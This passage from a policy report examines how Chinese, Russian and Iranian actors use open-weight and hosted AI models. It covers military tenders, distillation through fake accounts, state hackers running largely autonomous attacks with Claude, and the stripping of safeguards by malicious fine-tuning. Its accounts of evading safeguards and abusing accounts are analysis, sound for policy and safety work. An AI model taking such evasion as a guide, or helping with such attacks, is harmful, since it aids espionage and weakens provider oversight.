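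Patent applications reveal more institutions working with downloaded models, but don't always make clear which models they used. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 application by the National University of Defense Technology for a way to process satellite images. The application repeatedly names Llama 2 7B. Two months later, Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT researchers, and others applied to patent a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. Their application mentions Llama alongside BLOOM (an open model from an international research project) and Chinese models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan. The applicants may only have been listing models they thought would work.

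Chinese developers were already using Chinese models for intelligence work similar to ChatBIT's. In November 2023 the military software supplier DataExa showed an intelligence chatbot. Haver inferred from its promotional video that the chatbot ran on ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*, a 2024 paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes fine-tuning a GLM model to extract names, relationships and events from public text. Most of the researchers worked at an institute of the state missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

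DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models then changed what PLA units asked to buy. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents by late May 2025, far more than to ChatGLM or Alibaba's Qwen, but warns that the count includes repeated references to the same documents. According to NewsX, Reuters journalists later saw a dozen 2025 PLA tenders that indicated DeepSeek use and only one that mentioned Alibaba, though they could not verify every tender researchers had shown them. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of such documents within six months on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

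These tenders cover much more than office work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes one unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted it to control groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. McFaul and Bresnick support tighter chip controls, but they acknowledge that public tenders do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of several thousand requests from 2023 and 2024, concludes that the PLA appears ready to use AI to expand surveillance and to make deepfakes more systematically.

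It is much harder to find out what was delivered. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled it (Taipei Times, 2025). Haver identified only three likely attempts to acquire generative AI for intelligence work, plus 15 that she considered plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three had a published bidding result, for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease. Contract awards do at least show where to look. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services, and nearly three-quarters of them reported no state ownership, so watching only the big state arms makers would miss most of the suppliers.

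The firmest evidence of a released model in military service is that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command authorised DeepSeek's R1-70B to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data on local servers, according to The Independent. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) describes battlefield use as possibly a distant ambition. Intelligence use is probable, but the evidence comes from a seller. The software company TRS has suggested that two PLA universities use its intelligence model, which it built on DeepSeek's, and Haver notes that companies in this business have reason to exaggerate.

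Chinese officers and engineers also have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found that DeepSeek's models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and gave results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. One criticism, that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3 is more compact, cannot be right, because R1 is V3 with further training and has the same number of weights. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent".

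PLA buyers have clearly shifted to Chinese models, but less completely than a count of tenders suggests. Most of the evidence for 2024 comes from papers and patents, whose authors could use whatever was convenient, while most of the evidence for 2025 comes from tenders, and many PLA tenders require domestic technology. Part of the apparent shift therefore comes from the change in the type of document.

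A model with a Chinese name can also be built on an American one. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 by fine-tuning other developers' open models on R1's answers, and it built the 70-billion-weight version from Meta's Llama 3.3. The military hospital's "R1-70B" is therefore almost certainly a Llama model. One of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read shows that a PLA laboratory planned to run a "DeepSeek-70B" on 16 export-controlled Nvidia chips, and that model is almost certainly Llama too. Reuters journalists also found military-linked researchers distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models, in an investigation that MyJoyOnline carried in July 2026.

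### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Influence networks linked to Russia and China have used both foreign and domestic AI tools since at least 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a study by Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that EU and NATO countries support. This finding does not establish how much of the networks' work involved downloadable models.

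In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer-emergency team, CERT-UA, reported a clearer case, malware known as LAMEHUG. The program sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and got back commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face, which could in principle have blocked them, rather than running the weights themselves. Because the model came from China and the target was Ukraine, a releaser that looks only for attacks on itself would overlook the case.

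Much of the public reporting on AI use by Iran and North Korea comes from companies that run hosted models and can match accounts to known hackers. These reports miss the use of downloaded weights, and North Korea's army does not post its tenders online, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the two countries do not use such weights.

### Llama's descendants in Chinese industry

Published weights can strengthen a rival's companies as well as its army. Many commentators trace Chinese laboratories' lead in open weights to Llama. Separating a model's weights from its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, helps to test this claim. A developer that takes only the architecture avoids failed experiments and can use existing software more easily, but still has to pay for the training.

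Some Chinese developers built on Llama's weights. Llama handled Chinese poorly, so in spring 2023 a group of researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to its vocabulary, trained it further on Chinese text and published the result. Better-known companies mostly used Llama's architecture and trained their own weights. The Beijing start-up 01.AI did this for Yi-34B in November 2023, and drew criticism when outside developers noticed that it had renamed parts of Llama's design. DeepSeek's first general-purpose model, released the same month, also largely followed Llama's architecture but used DeepSeek's own weights.

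Several facts suggest that Llama did not cause China's rise in open weights. Tsinghua University and Zhipu offered researchers the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, six months before the first Llama, and released ChatGLM-6B less than three weeks after it. Most of Llama's design was already public, and its method of encoding each word's position in the text came from researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi. The Llama models of that period did not use the techniques that later reduced the computation needed to train and run DeepSeek's models, such as activating only a fraction of the weights at each step. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that copying Llama's structure made sense for a firm that wanted a product quickly, but that his company was looking for better structures.

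Llama saved the most time for firms that started late. 01.AI had a competitive model within a year of its founding, which would have been harder without a tested design and the software already written for it. The effect can't be tested directly, but a gain of months for the weaker firms fits these facts better than the claim that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have stayed behind. The stronger laboratories would probably have lost less without Llama.

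### Two readings of ChatBIT

*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats the case as a warning that open models contribute to military programmes while international forums pay little attention. This view has a reasonable basis. Military researchers obtained a capable American model without its developer's consent, adapted it with data from the internet, and faced no consequences for ignoring the licence. Others in the defence industry were doing similar things with Llama 2.

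Others see ChatBIT as proof that the PLA gained very little. Its base model was 16 months old when the paper appeared, and Chinese developers had by then published models of about the same size, including Baichuan-13B and Qwen-14B. Meta had a commercial reason to call the base model outdated, but the description was accurate. ChatBIT improved only slightly on Vicuna, and no unit is known to use it. When PLA requests for language models became common, most were for DeepSeek.

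The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the researchers would have done without Llama. The sceptics have the better case on the model itself, because ChatGLM or another Chinese base model would have worked nearly as well. The argument for concern is stronger on skills, because people who learn to collect military data, fine-tune a model and test it can apply those skills to the next one. Geng, for example, went on from ChatBIT to a patent application that covers several models. Even so, his team could have learned the same skills on Chinese weights from the spring of 2023, though with a weaker model at first.

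The sceptics' argument is about marginal risk, and it depends on the rival having something nearly as good at home. That was true for a 13-billion-weight model in 2024, but it would not be true for American weights well ahead of anything Chinese laboratories publish. The researchers who built ChatBIT have already shown that a licence would do little to delay a rival's use of such weights.

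## Tracing what rivals take from hosted models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still sends the model's answers to anyone who can open an account. Companies in a rival state can train their own models on those answers, and the state's hackers and weapons engineers can use them directly. Outsiders know about the PLA's use of Llama because Chinese researchers and buyers publish documents. Most of the evidence about hosted models comes from the companies that run them. These companies see far more than any outsider, but they also sell the models and compete with some of the firms they accuse.

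### How distillation transfers ability

Developers first used distillation on models they owned. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the stronger model (the teacher) gives word w the probability p(w) and the weaker model (the student) gives it q(w), the developer adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

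The sum covers all possible words and is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that puts 90% on one word and 8% on another. An outsider who uses a hosted model usually gets only the text, which means the one word w* that the teacher chose at each point. The sum then shrinks to

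−log q(w*)

An outsider can train the student model on the words the teacher model produced but not on how likely the alternatives were, so the outsider generally needs more answers to get the same result.

Distillation works well for skills that the collected answers show in detail. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In their November 2024 paper, they reported that the resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, on a difficult American mathematics competition. They also warned that developers who rely on distillation may stop innovating and come to depend on others'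 breakthroughs.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model trained on another model's answers gains abilities that those answers don't cover. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the models highly because they had picked up ChatGPT's fluent style, but on tasks the collected answers did not cover, the models closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more worrying result from the company's own research: a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gave no measurements. Both findings could be right, since the Berkeley models were small and learned mainly from chat, while recent distillers collect long chains of reasoning.

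The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A provider blocks some requests with separate programs that check prompts and answers, which stay on its servers. The distiller has to train its own model to refuse harmful requests, and may choose not to.

Distillation costs little compared with training from scratch, but it does not replace that training. Suppose a distiller collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each and pays $25 per million tokens. These are assumed figures, and long coding sessions would cost several times more:

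16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 × $25 = $800,000

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about $5.6 million of chip time, excluding earlier research. The 32 billion collected tokens equal about 0.2% of that text, so the distiller still needs a good model of its own to start from. Distillation saves the work of experts who would otherwise write and grade examples, and some of the experiments that would have failed, but these savings are harder to price. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use from one expensive query.

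### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly on coding and the use of software tools, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers, which can guide reinforcement learning, and others to have Claude write replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

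Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from account data and network addresses, and that other firms had seen the same actors on their own services. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's complaint named DeepSeek. Anthropic then wrote to the senior senators on the Banking Committee about Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). The letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories.

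| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
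| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. That increase does not show that distillation grew twelvefold, because Anthropic improved its detection during the year and would have found more even if the laboratories had changed nothing. The counts also cover different periods and leave out undetected distillation. Anthropic says SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic cannot count such purchases.

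Also, not every exchange produces a new training example. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu spent most of its exchanges in one ten-day period cleaning up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to improve its own training systems. That kind of help benefits a rival too, but it is closer to what any paying customer does.

Anthropic has several reasons to present the problem as serious. It loses business to cheap Chinese models, and it has long supported controls on chip exports. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, since large-scale copying also needs advanced chips. Many commentators were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.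 That history is relevant to whether the company deserves sympathy, but not to whether its counts are accurate. Outsiders cannot check the counts without the account records.

The Reuters review supports part of the story without relying on Anthropic. Researchers at Alibaba wrote openly in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described something similar. These papers establish that Chinese developers distil American models, but they contain nothing about fake accounts or hundreds of millions of exchanges. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The American companies object to breaches of their terms, which restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

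### The White House memo

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The administration promised in the memorandum to share more information with American developers, help them detect distillation and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

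Kratsios conceded in the memo that distillers cannot reproduce an American model's full abilities, but wrote that they sell similar products for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The article also describes the distillers as breaking into American networks, which confuses distillation with theft of model weights.

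NSTM-4 appeared three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and one day after a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions on distillers. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai read it as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from a Washington think tank that favours government action, called NSTM-4 too weak because it lacked specific ways to hold anyone accountable and did not address access to chips.

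### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

On 22 July Kratsios made a more specific charge, writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model released six days earlier. According to Quartz, he also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia servers and used others in Thailand. He did not publish the information behind either claim.

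China's embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded". The Commerce Ministry then said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. CSET points out that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry's one good argument was that Chinese and American models had come out too close together for copying to explain the Chinese ones.

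Some American researchers agreed. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that Fable had been public only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Fable had been on sale before the government's June directive led Anthropic to switch it off, but this adds only days to the time available.

Hancock's objection is convincing against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, since training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes far longer than two weeks. It is weaker against the idea that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers at the end of training, which could take much less time. MiniMax switched its collection to a new Claude model within a day, and the Shanghai researchers improved a large model with about 10,000 examples. Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had used Fable "for the development of" K3, which could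 mean either.

Anthropic's September report, however, describes Moonshot collecting answers on a large scale from Opus, an older line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable in that account. The only laboratory it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic had good reason to repeat the White House's charge if its own records confirmed it, and its head of public policy had thanked Kratsios for speaking out. The best-supported claim is therefore that Moonshot collected Opus answers while it was finishing K3, and even this depends on Anthropic's account alone.

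### How much distillation explains

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and both sides cited here have an interest in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

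Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models improve. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which does not copy another model's answers. He also argues that copying is not enough, because other developers could train on the outputs of K3 or Zhipu's GLM models and still have not caught up with them.

His argument applies to copying answers, but a hosted model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the problems, building the software environments in which the student model practises, and grading the results. Anthropic says that Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude in these ways. If so, American models contributed more than a count of copied answers would suggest, though their contribution is also harder to separate from ordinary use of a coding assistant.

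The best available test is what happens when providers make distillation harder. Zhipu missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on overseas computing threatened a longer delay. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter of the size, and said that a new design let it match much larger models.

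One unnamed person's account of one delayed model is thin evidence, and it suggests only that losing access to American models' answers delays a strong Chinese laboratory by weeks or months, not that it stops the laboratory's progress. Chinese laboratories have not closed the gap by collecting these answers, since the best American models were still well ahead in late November.

### State hackers and weapons engineers

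Rivals can also use a hosted model's answers without training a model on them. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Google reported in January 2025 that state-linked hackers were working faster with its Gemini model but had not gained new abilities.

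Later cases were more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude to carry out attacks with considerable autonomy. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2026 it reported that criminals, activists and other states' spies had since adopted this way of working.

The most damaging of the newer espionage cases is Russian. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the foreign intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion. Between them, the group's operators:

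- targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, as well as people connected to US foreign policy;
- took email from at least eight organisations;
- stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system;
- copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

Claude helped the group at every stage, whereas Cobalt Strike had given the SolarWinds intruders only one component.

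In the clearest case of an American model being used against the United States, a user linked to Iran used Claude to compile public information into handbooks for tracking American warships and to recommend targets. Most of the report's other cases harmed third countries, especially Ukraine and Israel.

The case closest to ChatBIT also involves the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Anthropic found that a researcher linked to the academy had used Claude to build software for planning how to jam radars and knock out air defences. The software had about 16 modules, went through 12 versions and modelled American Patriot and THAAD missile systems. Partway through, the researcher set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The project is much closer to military use than ChatBIT was, although it too was a simulation, and Anthropic did not report that any unit had adopted it.

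In some cases, the evidence of state involvement is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers as an espionage operation that targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments. But it did not say that the state directed them, and two of them were undergraduates. It also reported that all their hands-on intrusions were against victims in China.

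The report collects Anthropic's most notable cases, so it cannot show how common they are. A better guide is the 30-day search described in the biology section, which covered activity linked to adversary states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also says it found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The models' safeguards may have prevented such attacks, or Anthropic may have failed to recognise them, and outsiders cannot tell which from the report.

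### What a provider can see and stop

The provider of a hosted model can read prompts and answers, link accounts that behave alike and sometimes identify who is behind them. This gives its own country information about rivals. Anthropic, for example, learned which Taiwanese sites a PLA-linked researcher had listed as targets, and it passes some of its findings to the authorities.

Anthropic says it also learned about people who had never chosen to use Claude, because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. One customer, whom Anthropic judged to be affiliated with the PLA, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. Another was handling data from an agency of Russia's Defence Ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database. If the account is accurate, Chinese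 companies gave an American company access to sensitive Chinese and Russian state information.

A provider can also act on what it sees. Anthropic closed the accounts in these cases, and it now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model. Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Fable after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One provider's safeguards are therefore less effective when rivals can use a less protected model of similar ability.

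Banning an account does not keep a determined user out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave researchers covert access to Claude, including some who planned to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, but the operators returned within days. Monitoring also reduces privacy for honest customers. Providers promise some businesses not to store their prompts, and Anthropic now argues that it must keep some data to recognise misuse in fields such as biology.

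A provider also cannot recall what its model has already helped someone make. Anthropic banned a user who had designed a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering all three national networks. The ban ended the design work but did not shut down the system, which runs on local computers with a local model. Answers that Alibaba has already used to train Qwen cannot be recalled either.

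The publisher of a model's weights has none of these powers. The builder of the Taiwan targeting software, for example, ran another model alongside Claude on an internal network. Anthropic's ban cut off the builder's access to Claude but had no effect on the other model.

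## Estimating what a release adds to a rival's abilities

A developer has to estimate what a rival would gain from a model before publishing its weights. The gain depends on the model's ability, but also on what the rival already has and whether the rival can strip out the safeguards and train the model further.

The six-step procedure below uses the example of an American developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its strongest model, which is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Most public measurements concern hacking, and they may not carry over to radar design or biology.

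### Step 1: name the rival and its aim

An intelligence service that wants to read a foreign ministry's email and an army that wants to jam radars need different kinds of help. Before anyone runs a test, the reviewer should therefore write down who the rival is and what it is trying to do.

Developers rarely describe potential attackers in detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 developers' safety policies. Some are specific. The American start-up Magic, for example, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attackers. Only Google DeepMind's policy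 names states as the attackers, and only for hacking. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models anyone can download, have published very little on the subject.

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column below gives this report's own ratings for a large state's hacking service.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Zhang's criminal gang of five | A large state's hacking service |
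|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts | Extends what the field thinks possible | 3 of 5 | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Organisation | A few people sharing every job | Institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large permanent facilities | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
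| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The tiers suit gangs and terrorists better than they suit states. China, Russia and North Korea would all score near the top of every row, although a released model would add very different amounts to their abilities. Zhang's attributes also cover an attacker's means but not its motive. A reviewer assessing states needs to consider whether the rival trains its own models, how many advanced chips it can get, what data it holds and what it wants to do.

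Even so, a profile settles details that capability tests usually leave open, including who should do the testing, how long they have, how much they may spend and how hard they should try to get round the safeguards. Testers imitating an amateur might only try crafted prompts, while testers imitating a state should fine-tune the weights. Zhang wants developers to fix these choices in advance, as medical researchers register a trial's plan, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

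The conclusion can depend on which users a test imitates. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to leading chatbots answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only a search engine. This is good evidence about novices but almost none about a state laboratory, where the staff already know many of the answers.

### Step 2: list what the rival could use instead

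Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what substitutes already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a framework for open models in 2024. The reviewer names a threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and checks how well existing defences work against it. The reviewer then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they concluded that there was too little research to establish how much risk open models added.

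The risk without the release is harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on what the reviewer assumes the rival would otherwise have. The chatbot trial compared chatbots with a search engine and found a large difference. The difference would probably have been much smaller if the search-engine group had used a free downloadable model instead. For a developer about to publish another open model, the relevant comparison is with existing open models. Zhang points out that two laboratories may appear to measure the same added risk when they have started from different baselines.

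For a state, the list of substitutes should include at least:

- other downloadable models, whichever country they come from;
- models that the rival's own laboratories have built but not published;
- foreign hosted models, including those it can reach through fake accounts or resellers;
- people and ordinary software that can do the job without AI.

The reviewer should record when each substitute became available and whether it would serve the rival's aim. A foreign hosted model is a poor substitute when the work is secret, although a researcher linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science used Claude to plan radar jamming. A Chinese open model may be adequate for Russian hackers, as Qwen was for the operators of LAMEHUG.

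### Step 3: measure the lag

If the rival has no adequate substitute today, the reviewer needs to know how soon it will get one. The usual measure is the lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one.

Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared the models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

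The "not significantly better" test favours the open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, so under the stricter rule it had still not caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November.

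The size of the gap gives another way to check the figure. Open models trailed by eight points on average, and Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how the lag is defined. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models.

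The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that normally take a decade of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

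AISI also ran the models on longer exercises in simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking.

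AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few. The simulated networks also have no staff trying to stop the intruder, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. These conditions are the same for every model, so they affect comparisons between models less than they affect claims about real attacks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has newer and mostly longer figures. The estimates so far are:

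| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
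| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag on hacking had shortened, but Epoch's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for late 2026, and more of the recent evidence is near seven.

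The developer can then estimate how much time publishing the weights would save a rival by subtracting the model's age on the day of publication from the lag. If the result is negative, the time saved is zero.

| Model's age when its weights come out | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | None | 1 month |
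| 9 months | None | None |

For China, these figures are probably a little high, because Chinese laboratories make the leading open models and have each one before the public does. Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Chinese government could use a model at that stage, or one that a company never publishes. But distillation may be part of how Chinese laboratories catch up so quickly, and the lag could grow if American providers get better at preventing it.

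States that only download models, such as Iran and North Korea, would gain the same four to seven months as China from an American release today, because they can use whatever Chinese developers publish. If more Chinese firms kept their weights closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, these states' lag would grow but China's would not, so an American release would add more to Iran's abilities than to China's.

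The calculation changes again when a Chinese company releases the model. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 gave the US government almost no new ability, since the best American models were well ahead. K3 was the strongest model Russia or Iran could download, but only for a short time. GLM-5.2 came out in June, Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. If one of these companies had held back, downloaders would probably have waited a few more weeks. The wait would have been much longer only if the others had held back too.

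### Step 4: test the model without its safeguards

A developer should test what the model can do once a rival has removed its refusals. It should also test the model after further training on the harmful task, because a capable rival would do that training too.

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained it to answer harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology tasks, for which it could browse the web, and at hacking exercises. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open models that a rival could already download, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

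According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and the other open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. They thought the release might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but would not advance it substantially. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Zhang's summary mentions that the release could add new biological capabilities but omits how small OpenAI expected the addition to be.

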